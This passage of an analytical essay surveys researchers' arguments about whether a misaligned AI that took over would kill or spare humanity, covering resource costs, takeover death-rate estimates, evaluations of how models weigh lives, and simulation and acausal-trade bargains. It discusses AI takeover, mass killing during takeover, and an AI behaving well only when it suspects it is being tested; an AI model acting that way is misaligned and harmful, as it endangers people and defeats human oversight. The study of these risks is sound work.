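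Soares adds that an indifferent AI would take both the Sun and the biosphere, provided that the biosphere yielded more energy than it took to harvest. It would also have a reason to get rid of people, since a species that has built one superintelligence might build another. This second reason seems weaker because, as a commenter on his essay replies, several superintelligent guards for every human would use little energy compared with the humans themselves.

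An AI with modest aims might not want Earth's resources, but Yudkowsky argues that if an AI ran off to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company that made it would call it a failure and build another. Greenblatt similarly notes that if several AIs hold power, one that wants to expand quickly is enough to endanger people unless the others stop it or reach an agreement with it.

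Christiano argues that, because so few resources are at stake, even a tiny preference for keeping humans or for getting rid of them would decide what the AI does.

### Would an AI care a little?

Christiano points out that humanity would spend far more than a trillionth of its yearly income, or about $100, on all sorts of causes, such as protecting the environment, helping aliens, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods people are fairly sure don't exist. He thinks that minds form preferences in a messy way, and that many routes could lead an AI to care slightly about the civilisation that created it. He knows of no intelligent system that would robustly not care at all. He says doubts about AI psychology could bring his probability of slight care down to 50%, but not to 10%.

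Nesov thinks AI systems might come to care about humans somewhat, because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and developers' attempts to align them might partly succeed. People probably wouldn't let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it took almost no resources and carried no risk, and he thinks AI systems might have about that much concern for humans. He also thinks they would have little reason to treat people badly. Factory-farmed animals suffer as a side effect of being useful to farmers, but a technologically mature superintelligence would have no use for humans.

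A commenter objects that humans have a bad record with indigenous peoples and with species they drove to extinction, so an AI trained on human data might be no better. The comparison only partly holds, because the people who did the damage usually gained something by it, whereas Nesov assumes that preserving humans would take only a tiny share of the AI's resources. But a tiny share can still be a large amount, since a billionth of 4 billion galaxies is four galaxies.

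Whether an AI that cares slightly about humans would keep them alive depends heavily on how that care works. One AI might set aside a small share of whatever it has, like someone who gives a fixed percentage of her income to charity. That AI would save humanity easily. Another might put a fixed, low value on humans and compare it with the best alternative use of the same matter. Humans would then have to be worth more to it than four galaxies of whatever it likes best. Both AIs would rather humans lived than died, but Greenblatt's estimate requires something like the first kind of care, and it isn't obvious which kind training would produce.

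Soares doubts that training would produce either. In *niceness is unnatural*, he argues that human kindness evolved only because it happened to correlate with reproductive success, and that many of its details could have turned out differently. Those details would be different in a very different mind, and humans probably wouldn't recognise the result as kindness. He thinks making an AI care even slightly, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem.

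A commenter on Greenblatt's notes adds that a takeover would itself be evidence about the AI's motives, because developers who knew how to make an AI care about people for their own sake could probably have prevented it. This is a good reason to lower the estimate, but it isn't clear by how much, since preventing a takeover might require an AI to care about humans a great deal, and Greenblatt's argument requires only about a billionth as much.

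### Care for what?

An AI could care about something to do with humans and still not keep any humans as they are. Yudkowsky and Soares make this objection in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also on their book's website. Even people who want to protect nature might, if they had the power, remove the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise want to change it first.

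Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose that the AI gives a billionth of its resources to "free people getting what they want". It could grant every wish within some energy budget, including, eventually, somebody's wish for humanity to end. It could govern people by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, even if they came to resent it. Or it could count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares use these examples to show that an AI could care slightly about humanity in many ways, and they think very few of those ways would turn out well.

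Some of these examples seem to me more worrying than others for bare survival. Deciding which wishes to grant is hard, but nearly everyone has the simple wish not to be killed. An AI that cared about what existing people want could ask them, and would learn at once that they object to being killed or rewritten. But an AI that merely liked having humans around, as some people like having horses around, might prefer to replace existing people with a version it liked better.

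A commenter on Soares's essay suggests a motive that would avoid this problem. AI systems that have learned from human culture might respect the boundaries of any being that matters morally, without being especially fond of humans. They wouldn't want to create humans if there weren't any, but they would leave existing humans alone, as they would octopus people. An AI with this motive wouldn't look for the best possible human-like thing to replace humanity. Whether AI systems would learn such respect, and keep it while redesigning themselves, is as uncertain as whether they would learn kindness.

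Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he doesn't count it as survival if the AI builds an improved imitation of them. Greenblatt defines death similarly broadly, so the two would mostly agree that humans had died in that case. They disagree about how often an AI that cared slightly would keep the original humans alive instead of replacing them.

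### How current models weigh human lives

Current language models have already absorbed a great deal of human writing, so experiments on them bear on Nesov's suggestion, at least weakly.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), researchers had models choose between outcomes, such as different numbers of lives saved in different countries. They used the choices to estimate how much a model values each outcome, and so how many lives in one group it would trade for a life in another. GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. It also valued the wellbeing of other AI agents more than that of some humans.

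These exchange rates may not be fixed features of a model. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's ranking of countries changes with its deployment context. A model might therefore rank lives differently while doing a job than it does in a bare questionnaire.

Models also seem less biased towards humans as a species than people are. Most of the models in *Speciesism in AI* (2025) scored lower than human participants on a scale of prejudice against animals. Asked whether to save a human or a chimpanzee with equal mental abilities, all seven models were neutral. When the chimpanzee had greater mental abilities than the human, five of the seven favoured the chimpanzee and the other two stayed neutral. This could be bad for humans if they had to compete with a superintelligence for resources, because an AI that valued beings by their mental abilities could care about humans and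 still rank them far below itself.

*ABHBench* (2026) makes this kind of conflict explicit by giving the model a stake. The model has to decide whether to sacrifice an android to save a human or, in some variants, to save information that could save humans. The researchers use these variants to show that context affects how models weigh the two sides.

Other results suggest that models treat humans and AI systems somewhat differently, but that the gap may be shrinking. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) gave ten models dilemmas and ranked the values that guided their choices. On average, justice ranked 6.9 places higher when the choice affected humans than when it affected other AIs, and privacy 5.9 places higher. More capable models had more similar priorities in the two cases. That could mean that they apply the same principles to both, which doesn't by itself favour humans.

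Even models that care about human welfare may not weigh it as people would. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared how people and models chose between patients. In several cases where the considerations conflicted, most models chose a different patient than most people did.

*HarvestBench* (2026) is perhaps the closest parallel to an AI's industrial expansion. It tests whether AI agents will give something up to avoid killing animals in their way. The researchers collected 7,201 decisions from nine models. Terra ran over 0.4% of the animals, while GPT-4o mini ran over 98.8%. Models ran over wild animals more often than farm animals. When the researchers removed references to moral behaviour from the instructions, models almost always ran over the animals. Turning off the models' step-by-step reasoning also increased deaths, but by less.

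So at least some models will go to some trouble for weaker creatures. But how much they do depends heavily on a few sentences of instructions, and after a takeover nobody would be there to write them. The choices were also simulated, and the models had very little power, so the results provide almost no evidence about what a superintelligence would want after it had reflected on its values, changed itself and gained control of its own training.

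### Greenblatt's estimate from its parts

In September 2025 Greenblatt estimated that a takeover by misaligned AI would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction within 300 years. Averaging over all the possible outcomes, he expected about 50% of the people alive at the time of the takeover to die because of it. He calls his notes low-effort, but he gives a number for each step, so readers can see where the totals come from.

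He starts with industrial expansion. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cares or because somebody else gives it an incentive, for example through acausal trade. But a small motive might not be enough, for three main reasons:

- The AI might be impatient, so that a month's delay costs it far more than a millionth of what it values.
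- Several AIs might be racing each other to expand, and any that paused to protect people could lose a large share of the resources.
- The AI might never get round to it. Human organisations are bad at acting on very small, unusual priorities, and an AI might be too.

He gives these reasons a combined 20% chance of defeating a small motive. He then lowers that to 15%, because there is perhaps a 30% chance that the AI's motive is large, meaning that it would spend more than a thousandth of its resources on keeping people alive. So the chance that a motive exists and is strong enough is:

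0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 72%

Some AIs wouldn't want to expand quickly anyway, which raises the chance of safety from industrial expansion to about 75%.

The second source of deaths is the takeover itself. An AI that was only slightly stronger than humanity might kill large numbers of people to win, or to stop them from fighting back later. Failed attempts by other AIs could kill many more. But an AI might want to keep human allies for a while, and mass killing could provoke a stronger response. Greenblatt thinks the death toll could be anywhere from almost nobody to most of humanity.

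Third, the AI might want to kill people. Humans are so prominent in its training that it might develop odd preferences about them, or it might kill or harm them to carry out a threat against somebody else. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that AI systems have no intrinsic reason to want to dominate or exterminate humans, because developers and users select them for being helpful. Even if this is right, it removes only the smallest of the three causes, since an AI could still boil the oceans for other reasons and kill people as a side effect.

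| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | About 30% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | No separate figure | 5% | About 25% |
| An active wish to kill | 8% | 4% | No separate figure |

Adding up the chances of extinction gives 15% + (0.85 × 5%) + 4%, or about 23%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die. The average share killed is therefore:

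25% + (0.75 × 35%) ≈ 51%

Greenblatt's extinction estimate depends mostly on whether the AI has a motive to keep humans alive. He says that if an AI with effectively all power had no such motive, all humans would die. His 15% estimate for extinction through industrial expansion equals the chance that this motive is missing, though he doesn't say he derived it this way.

A commenter on the notes accepts the general argument but gives at most a 10–15% chance that the AI would care even a little. He attributes about 1% to preferences the AI gets from training, 1% to acausal trade with humans elsewhere who succeeded at alignment, and 5–10% to trade with aliens. If the AI did pick up a goal involving humans, he expects that crude simulated people who praised its work all day would usually satisfy that goal. Replacing the 85% in Greenblatt's calculation with the commenter's 10–15%, and changing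 nothing else, would raise the chance of extinction to about 90%.

The average death toll depends less on motive. On Greenblatt's numbers, the takeover itself would kill about a quarter of humanity on average, even if the AI were certain to spare people during its industrial expansion. That part of the estimate depends on how strong the AI is when it tries to take over and whether it has rivals.

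Christiano puts more weight on competition between AIs than Greenblatt does. He thinks fighting between powerful AIs is the most likely way humanity would die. Moving a few days faster gains almost nothing for AIs as a group, but it could let one of them take a much larger share of resources, so each might sacrifice people to keep up. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could get far ahead quickly. If he is right, people are safer from wars between AIs, but their survival depends even more on what one AI wants.

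Greenblatt has also changed his estimates a lot. In the discussion under Soares's essay, he gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill over 99% of people and a one-in-three chance that it would kill everyone. He later revised the 50% to 20%. In the same discussion, Christiano put the chance of billions of deaths at about 50%. Nesov put the chance of extinction at 20%, but his estimate is for the current course of AI development and doesn't assume a takeover. These people have read each other's arguments, so their rough agreement isn't much independent support.

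### From an intact Earth to a data archive

If an AI wanted to preserve humanity, it could choose between several forms of preservation. Some would take far more resources than others, and only some would leave humans awake and able to ask for anything.

| What the AI keeps | Rough cost | Who could still act |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth, mostly intact | Probably under a billionth of long-run resources | People on Earth, with land and an economy of their own |
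| People in shelters | Less than an intact Earth; mostly a short delay | The people inside, who depend on the AI for air, food and power |
| Running uploads | About a trillionth, perhaps less | The uploads, on computers that the AI controls |
| Stored brain scans | Less than running uploads | Nobody, unless the AI runs the scans |
| Genetic and cultural data | The least | Nobody; everyone now alive would be dead |

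Only the first three would leave anyone able to act, and people could do less in each than in the one before. People on an intact Earth could still grow food and build things without the AI's help. People in a shelter might be able to refuse to cooperate, but the AI could cut off their air. The AI could pause, copy or edit an upload, possibly without the upload knowing.

If humanity were restarted from data, no living humans would be left to raise the first generation. In the version sketched under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, AIs would therefore pretend to be human society at first.

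*epistle to the successor*, an appeal addressed to a future AI, argues that the AI will know much more later and should keep its options open. Sparing the biosphere would take resources, but it might take fewer than destroying it and bringing it back. Resurrected humans would also be less inclined to trust the AI. This gives the AI a reason to keep people alive only if it thinks it might later want them as more than specimens.

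The AI's reason for preserving humans would therefore affect how it preserved them. If it only wanted something to sell to aliens who might turn up in a billion years, stored brain scans would be enough, and waking anyone would use resources unnecessarily. If it respected the wishes of people who already exist, it would have a reason to keep them alive and awake, because most of them would ask for that.

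## Could simulations or distant traders give it a reason to spare us?

An AI that cared nothing for humans might still keep them alive if somebody else made it worthwhile. That could be a civilisation running the AI in a simulation, a civilisation too far away to contact, or aliens the AI expects to meet one day. The case for each rests on reasoning and some arithmetic, and there is no experimental evidence for or against it.

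### From Nelson's promise to Matolcsi's proposal

In 2007 Rolf Nelson suggested on the SL4 message board that people could deter a rogue AI by making a promise. The AI might, for example, be about to turn the Earth into computer hardware to calculate some number to 400 decimal places. Nelson would promise in advance that, if humanity got a friendly AI instead, he would ask it to build a copy of the rogue one with the same beliefs and observations. He would let the copy finish its calculation if it reformed, but switch it off before then if it tried to destroy mankind. A real rogue AI that had read the Internet would know about the promise, and it couldn't be sure it wasn't the copy.

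*Things that could go wrong*, a blog post from December 2007, presents the idea as a possible last line of defence, not a foolproof first one. The same blog discusses an earlier thought experiment by the philosopher Adam Elga, in which Dr. Evil learns that he may be a duplicate whom his enemies will torture unless he surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should surrender, but was not entirely comfortable with that conclusion.

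The philosopher Nick Bostrom later discussed the idea briefly in *Superintelligence*. He called it "anthropic capture", meaning that an AI behaves well because it thinks it may be in a simulation whose makers will reward it. ("Anthropic" here refers to reasoning about one's own position as an observer, not to the AI company.) Whether anyone could run such simulations depends on how much computing power later civilisations will have. *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) argued that we can set a minimum for this fairly confidently by counting only mechanisms that people already understand. *Message to Any Future AI*, a text written for AI systems to find, also uses Nelson's idea in arguing that simulators are probably testing the reader's benevolence.

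Matolcsi (2024) gives the most detailed version of the plan in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He doesn't claim any part of it is new, and he says the title is misleading because the plan involves paying the AI, not tricking it.

### The argument step by step

Matolcsi first assumes that some civilisations like ours succeed in aligning their AI and go on to control a large part of the universe.

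Some people in those civilisations then spend a little of their wealth on simulating societies that are about to build AGI. The simulations have to fool an AI that is just clever enough to take over its world and hasn't yet built anything much cleverer. If computer simulations weren't convincing enough, a civilisation could let life evolve on real planets under a sky of fake stars and watch through tiny robots.

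Next, the simulators reward AIs that spare their makers. To pass the simulators' test, an AI that has taken over must stop anyone from building a dangerous rival, otherwise leave people unharmed, and rewrite its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do all this before it becomes much more intelligent or starts testing whether its world is real. If it passes, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it fails, they stop it, and the most it can expect is a server to run on.

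Finally, an AI that has taken over a real planet has to choose without knowing whether its world is real or simulated, because it sees nothing that would distinguish the two. If it binds itself not to harm the people on Earth and then discovers that its world is real, it can still conquer the rest of the universe, but it can no longer harm them.

### The odds and the price

Suppose 100 civilisations build AI. Fifty keep control of it and run two simulations each. The other fifty lose control. There are then 100 simulated AIs and 50 real ones that escaped control, so an AI that can't tell which of these it is should think it has a two-thirds chance of being simulated.

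By sparing people, it gains ten planets if it is simulated and gives up one if it is real. On average it gains:

(2/3 × 10) − (1/3 × 1) ≈ 6.3 planets

With this reward, sparing people is worthwhile if the AI thinks it has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being in such a simulation.

A much smaller chance of being tested could be enough if the reward for sparing us were bigger. A commenter on *Alignment by default* asks whether a superintelligence wouldn't put that chance well above 4.5 in 10 billion, which is Earth's share of sunlight. Another replies that a probability that small has to be weighed against other tiny probabilities, such as the chance that surviving humans fight back by creating another AI. This is a good reply to anyone who relies on a minute chance of being tested, but it matters much less if the chance really is two thirds.

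A reward of one planet may be too small, because the AI would also lose time by sparing people. Matolcsi estimates that an AI delayed by a year would lose at most 1 part in 100 million of the resources it could reach, even if aliens were expanding towards it. The simulators would have to increase the reward to make up for this loss.

How much would they have to pay? Let *s* be the share of civilisations that keep control, *n* the number of simulations each of them runs, *r* the reward in each simulation, and *c* what a real AI gives up by sparing people. For every *sn* simulated AIs there are 1 − *s* real ones, so an AI that wants as much as possible should spare people if:

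*snr* > (1 − *s*)*c*, or equivalently *nr* > *c*(1 − *s*)/*s*

The left-hand side of the second version, *nr*, is the total that each successful civilisation pays out. If *c* is 1 part in 100 million, the total depends on the success rate as follows:

| Share of civilisations that keep control | Share of its resources each must pay out |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | More than 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 10 | More than 9 in 100 million |
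| 1 in 1,000 | More than about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | More than about 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | Practically everything |

The scheme therefore requires few resources over a wide range of success rates, but is impossible at rates below that range. The table assumes that successful civilisations and victorious AIs end up with equally large territories, and that doubling an AI's resources doubles their value to it.

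The number of simulations matters to this kind of AI only because it affects the total reward. A million simulations offering ten planets each are worth the same to it as one simulation offering ten million. Matolcsi accepts this but would still run many simulations, because the first AI to take over might reason less consistently and be more swayed by the thought that it is probably in a simulation. Soares objects that the hard part would then be getting an AI with exactly that quirk.

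### Trade without simulations

If the number of simulations doesn't matter, the proposal is basically a trade. Humans who succeed at alignment use some of their resources to further the goals of an AI that defeated other humans, and that AI spares the humans it defeated. Neither side can contact the other, so this would be acausal trade.

A simpler case with a similar structure helps explain why someone might trade with a party they will never meet. A driver who is very good at reading people finds a man stranded in a desert. She will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her when they get there. Once he is safe in town, he gains nothing by paying. But he is better off being someone who would pay, because otherwise she would leave him in the desert. Acausal trade relies on the same kind of prediction, but both sides have to make it.

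According to causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its action causes, so an AI that followed it would have no reason to trade with a stranger it can't affect. It could still respond to Matolcsi's simulations, because if it might be inside one, sparing people might directly cause the reward. Matolcsi thinks there is a decent chance that the first AI to take over will reason in roughly this way.

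Both sides can gain because they value resources differently. The usual toy example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and doesn't care where they are. Many humans would care far more about saving everyone on Earth than about having ten more planets when they already have billions. Matolcsi is one of them, but he admits that the trade is bad for a total utilitarian, who wants as much wellbeing as possible and could fill ten planets with happy people.

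Soares had earlier argued in an essay that decision theory doesn't entitle humans to nice things from a superintelligence. He says an AI capable of acausal trade is no friendlier than any other, and would cooperate only if it expected to end up with more paperclips. The other party's side of the trade also has to depend on what this particular AI will do. If humans release an AI because they guess it has a 50% chance of keeping a bargain, they would release a treacherous one on the same guess, so the AI gains nothing by keeping its side. Matolcsi's version avoids this problem because the other party has a superintelligence of its own, which can check what the simulated AI did.

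### Insurance between civilisations

Greenblatt's estimate of deaths from takeover includes incentives of this kind. He also defends a broader version in which different species insure each other. He argues that a civilisation that doesn't yet know whether it will keep control of its AI has a reason to favour an arrangement where those that keep control use some of their resources to save those that don't. He compares this to a society in which every child has a 1 in 10 chance of becoming extremely rich. A ten-year-old there should gladly promise a millionth of her possible fortune in return for good health insurance if she turns out poor.

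No civilisation at our stage could sign such a contract. A winning civilisation's aligned AI would later have to work out which of the losing civilisations would have used resources to save others if they had won, and use its own resources to save them.

In an example from Soares, each winner gives up a millionth of its resources, only 1 in 1,000 civilisations wins, and another factor of 1,000 is lost to the overhead of trading and to outbidding others. Each losing civilisation then gets about a trillionth of a universe. With 4 billion reachable galaxies of perhaps 100 billion stars each, that is some 400 million stars, but only a ten-thousandth of what Matolcsi thinks an AI might lose by waiting a year. It might be enough to run people as uploads, which Greenblatt estimates would take about a trillionth, but not to make an AI in a hurry wait a year.

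Soares also doubts that a civilisation like ours could join the insurance pool on good terms. He compares us to a lifelong smoker who already has a huge tumour, with whom nobody wants to share cancer insurance. Greenblatt answers that you would want to join at ten, before you started smoking, and that humanity doesn't yet know whether it is one of the competent civilisations. He expects more than 1 in 1,000 of the civilisations that look about as competent as ours does now to keep control, even in most of the worst cases. Soares thinks this is too optimistic because failures may be strongly correlated. If alignment is much too hard for a species like ours, almost every similar civilisation will fail too, and hardly anyone in the pool will be able to contribute.

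### Aliens the AI might meet

An AI could also keep something of humanity to sell. If it expected to meet aliens who cared about species destroyed by AIs, it could scan people's brains and offer the scans in exchange for a star or two. This would be an ordinary trade between parties that can meet and check the goods, so it would not require simulations or acausal reasoning.

Soares thinks most of the hope in the more exotic proposals comes down to this kind of sale. A civilisation could hide from a young AI, watch whether it gave up one star for its makers, and give it two if it did. Or the civilisation could introduce itself, buy the makers for one star and give them another to live on. Either way, the AI gains one star and its makers get one. In the discussion under Matolcsi's post, Soares says the simpler version makes it easier to see that the outcome would probably be strange, because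 some buyers would be kind but others would want humans for their own purposes. He is also willing to describe a future in which the AI destroys humanity and sells the scans as one where "the AI kills us all".

Matolcsi still wants people to run simulations, because an AI might eventually discover that no kind aliens are within its reach. If it knew that winning civilisations also ran convincing simulations, it would still have a reason to spare people in the meantime.

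### Who would pay, and with what?

The table above assumes a reasonable number of winners, but Soares thinks there may be almost none. He argues in terms of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which history keeps splitting into branches. If you give humanity a 50% chance of aligning its AI because you don't know how hard the problem is, it doesn't follow that half the branches succeed. If the problem is too hard for people like us, nearly all branches might fail.

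Suppose a branch needed 75 lucky coin flips to succeed. The winners' combined resources, weighted by how rare they are, would come to:

(1/2)⁷⁵ × 4 billion galaxies × 100 billion stars ≈ 0.01 stars

Even if they spent everything, they couldn't buy a star for the losers.

Matolcsi replies that the traders could come from branches that split off 200 years ago, not just today, or from any civilisation similar enough to ours to think of the same proposal. He also thinks history is too chaotic for the outcome to be that fixed, since a war over Taiwan or one politician's whim might change it. He argues that if 75 coin flips weren't enough to save humanity, no single person's work on AI safety could make much difference, and Soares would do more good by buying malaria nets. Greenblatt adds that if one good researcher's existence lowers the risk by even 1 in 10 billion, and chance decided whether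 that researcher was born, then a single coin flip can affect the risk far more than Soares thinks all 75 could.

Soares agrees that going back 50 years would make success much easier, because different people would be born. He thinks branches that split off only a few years ago probably couldn't be saved with 75 flips, though he says he hasn't thought about it in detail. His remaining worry is whether the payers would then care about us. People who split off recently would recognise us as themselves, but few of them may have survived. Civilisations that split off long ago might have many survivors, but they would have a vast number of failed worlds to save and no special reason to choose ours.

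Even rich survivors might prefer to spend their resources on something else. Wei Dai, a decision theorist commenting on the post, says that nothing people promise today would bind them after they had won, just as a rich adult would ignore a childhood vow to spend all his money on comic books. Matolcsi thinks the adult might well keep a promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his fortune on action figures. Dai doesn't think this helps much. Most people today value extra money less as they get richer, but future utilitarians might value every planet as much as the last, so losing even a tiny share would matter more to them than to us.

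Another commenter isn't sure it makes sense to spend resources on a distant doomed Earth when the winners could use fewer to recreate that Earth in their own universe. This would give the people there good lives, but it wouldn't stop the AI from killing anyone where the takeover happened. Matolcsi cares about preventing those deaths, and he doesn't need everyone to agree with him. If the winners divided the universe equally among 8 billion people, 80 of them would together own the hundred-millionth that might be lost to a year's delay. They would have to give up more than this to leave a margin or to make up for a low success rate, but a small minority would still own enough, if people were free to spend their shares as they liked.

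### Could the AI tell that its world is real?

Soares argues that humans today couldn't fool a superintelligence, because the real world contains vastly more computing power than any simulation they could build. Some things are also very hard to fake, such as the global stock market's reaction to a superintelligence's trades, which might require simulating the traders' brains. Matolcsi agrees about today's humans, but the simulators he imagines would have the resources of many galaxies and could interfere with the AI's senses, perhaps even its thinking. The AI also wouldn't know what kind of physics or computers existed outside the simulation.

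A subtler objection is that no civilisation could simulate more than a tiny fraction of all possible AIs. An AI might then reason that it would be an extraordinary coincidence for anyone to have simulated its particular planet and history, and conclude that it is real. Matolcsi answers that its history would be just as much of a coincidence in the real world. If the AI learns that its planet has a certain gravity and that its makers have two eyes, these facts should surprise it equally whether or not it is simulated, so its estimate should stay at two thirds.

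Soares at first rejected this, but Matolcsi persuaded him while they were drafting the terms of a bet to be settled by a panel of judges. Soares now accepts that AIs should take the deal if the simulations are convincing and the simulated AIs have the same range of goals as real ones. He still thinks it would be hard to convince a superintelligence that it might be in a simulation when it isn't. Another commenter still argues that an ideal reasoner would notice a difference.

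An AI might spare humans only if it found that it was in a simulation, just as some carmakers' software cut emissions only when it recognised a test. Matolcsi's deadline is meant to prevent this by making the AI bind itself before it can find out. But to rewrite its own goals reliably, the AI would have to solve much of the alignment problem, which could take a long time, and avoid learning too much in the meantime. This seems a more serious problem than the quality of the simulations, because an AI that had just taken over would normally try to become more intelligent as soon as it safely could.

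### Rival simulators and threats

Soares says an AI's simulators might want it to be kind, but they might equally reward it for pursuing its own goals well, or for filling the universe with corkscrews. If opposite wishes were equally common among simulators, their rewards would cancel out and the AI could ignore them all. Matolcsi thinks they wouldn't cancel out. He argues that the beings with the most obvious reason to simulate Earth at this moment are the descendants of civilisations like ours, and that those with human values have at least as much reason to do it as victorious AIs. But he can't rule out that an AI would think of many other simulators and become too uncertain to care.

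A victorious AI could also run simulations and reward young AIs that killed everyone. A commenter points out that if AIs usually win, they will have far more resources for this than humans will. Matolcsi replies that running simulations takes few resources and that most of the resources would go to the rewards. Some humans would give up many planets to save one inhabited Earth, but an AI that values all planets equally would never give up more than one planet to gain one. So he expects humans to offer more than the AI would.

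Nelson's original promise is also weak because it includes a punishment. Soares argues that a sensible agent ignores threats, because agents that give in to them attract more of them. An early commenter on Nelson's idea noted that an AI could go further and make itself unable to understand such threats before it looked at the outside world. Matolcsi doesn't want to threaten anyone, partly for moral reasons. He would never torture a simulated AI, and even one that killed everyone in its simulation could have a server to live on. For an AI that wants paperclips, the simulations are a chance to get more of them. But Soares thinks the scheme would amount to a threat against an AI that cares about the experiences of all its copies, because the simulators would create copies and give worse lives to those that refused.

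The proposal could also fail for more ordinary reasons. An AI might want something so terrible that no decent civilisation would agree to provide it. It might reject the argument and prefer one planet it can see to ten that it can't. Or it might kill billions of people while taking over, because a better chance of controlling the universe would matter much more to it than losing a few planets.

### What a successful bargain would buy

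Matolcsi lists what he would pay for, so that an AI could guess what simulators might want:

- Ten planets for leaving people alone on Earth, with deductions for everyone the AI killed while taking over.
- Two planets for permanently leaving at least some people alive and free, or for keeping everyone only as uploads with experiences like those of physical people.
- Up to ten more for improvements to Earth that he would approve of and that the people living there didn't really object to.

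He calls the numbers made up, but they show how modest the request is. Humans would get Earth, some protection and perhaps a few benefits, while the AI kept the rest of the universe. He calls that outcome a huge tragedy on any view that values what humanity could have done with the cosmic endowment.

It would also give the people on Earth very little influence. The AI would spare them to please its possible simulators, even if it had no interest in what the people themselves wanted. The simulators would have the leverage and use it on people's behalf. The one exception is the third item on the list, which gives the inhabitants a weak veto over changes to their planet, but only because the simulators chose to include it.

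An AI that cared only about its own survival or about finishing a limited task wouldn't need a universe, so it might accept a much better deal for humans. Matolcsi would guarantee the survival of a simulated AI of this kind if it handed power to a successor aligned with humans. It would get a 50% chance if it only spared people, and at most 25% if it harmed them needlessly. A real AI might then give power back, which would end human disempowerment. But Matolcsi says it could instead keep the universe, simulate its own early life many times and let every copy succeed. He doesn't know which it would choose.

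### Does anything depend on people now?

Matolcsi published his proposal partly so that a future AI would find it. If the AI sees that people in danger sincerely want to make this trade, it has some evidence that similar people who survived would carry it out. He also thinks our decision to make the trade helps save us in a small way, because people in luckier branches who resemble us will tend to decide the same way. Soares compares this to a child who watches a firefighter rescue a woman and says he would do the same if he were big and strong. The child may mean it, but he deserves almost none of the credit for the rescue. Matolcsi thinks the comparison fails if the people carrying out the trade are genetic copies of people alive today, because their decisions would be much more closely linked to ours.

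A firm promise could also do harm. One commenter warns that acausal trade could be very dangerous and that people should promise only to think carefully about the scheme after they have won. Matolcsi accepts that a blanket commitment would be unwise while nobody knows how to handle blackmail. He suggests a conditional promise to honor the deal if the trade-offs still look about the same and no serious new drawbacks have appeared. Another commenter doubts that promises matter at all, because a young AI that didn't know whether survivors would honor the deal could put the chance at 50%, and the deal would still be worth taking.

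The resources for these simulations or trades have to come from civilisations that keep control of their AI. A third commenter therefore describes trade as a multiplier on success that doesn't change which actions are best. Anything that makes alignment more likely also increases the number of civilisations that can help others and reduces the number that need help.

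## Would trade, property and votes still give humans power?

If a distant civilisation paid an AI to spare humanity, that civilisation would hold the leverage. To have leverage of their own, people would need something that AI systems wanted and couldn't simply take. Today, people have their work, property and votes. Current law doesn't let an AI own anything or enforce a contract, so the evidence on whether these would still give people leverage comes from simple economic models and historical comparisons.

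Most of this debate is about a period when humans and many AI systems share one economy. It also matters after a takeover if several AI systems emerge from it and keep trading with one another, because humans might then keep a place in that trade.

### Would AI systems pay for human work?

A worker can be worse than a machine at everything and still gain by trading with it. Suppose a human and an AI each get one unit of energy a day. With it, the human can make 1 unit of research or 4 units of crafts, and the AI can make 100 units of research or 200 of crafts. An extra unit of research costs the human 4 crafts but costs the AI only 2, so the human is the relatively cheap source of crafts. Economists call this comparative advantage. If the two swap 3 crafts for 1 unit of research, both come out ahead:

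| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 research, 0 crafts | 1 research, 1 craft |
| AI | 99 research, 2 crafts | 99 research, 3 crafts |

Making the AI a thousand times more productive at both tasks wouldn't change this, because it would still give up 2 crafts for each unit of research.

But in the example, the human gets her energy for free. Suppose she has to buy it, and the AI could use it to run a second copy of itself. The copy would turn one unit of energy into 200 crafts, while she can turn it into 4. Even everything she made would cover only 2% of what the energy was worth to the AI. Comparative advantage means that both sides do better by trading than by not trading, but it doesn't guarantee a wage that anyone can live on.

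Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, agree that if AI systems were short of energy, human work wouldn't be worth the energy it used. Such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". But an AI might instead be short of computer chips, which people don't need to live. In one example, an AI wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. Its chips can't look for primes while they are steering a repair robot, so it hires people to look after its servers and pays them in things it can easily spare, such as energy or vaccine formulas. As the AI gets better at finding primes, its chip time becomes more valuable and it has more reason to hire people.

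This could keep people employed for longer than many expect, but only while chips are scarcer than energy. An AI economy with its own chip factories could keep making more chips until energy or raw materials ran short, and humans need both.

Some human work might survive for other reasons. Salib and Goldstein suggest that robots might remain clumsier than human hands at delicate tasks and, more speculatively, that AI systems trained on human writing might prefer humans to do certain jobs. People could also keep working for one another, but selling each other services such as haircuts would bring no new energy into the human economy.

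People would earn far more from owning things than from working. If the human in the example owned two units of energy, she could live on one and rent the other to the AI for almost 200 crafts, about 50 times what she could make by working. Once AI systems can do every job more cheaply, people's income would have to come from land, companies, power stations and other property, and would last only as long as AI systems accepted that people owned it.

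### Would AI systems respect human property?

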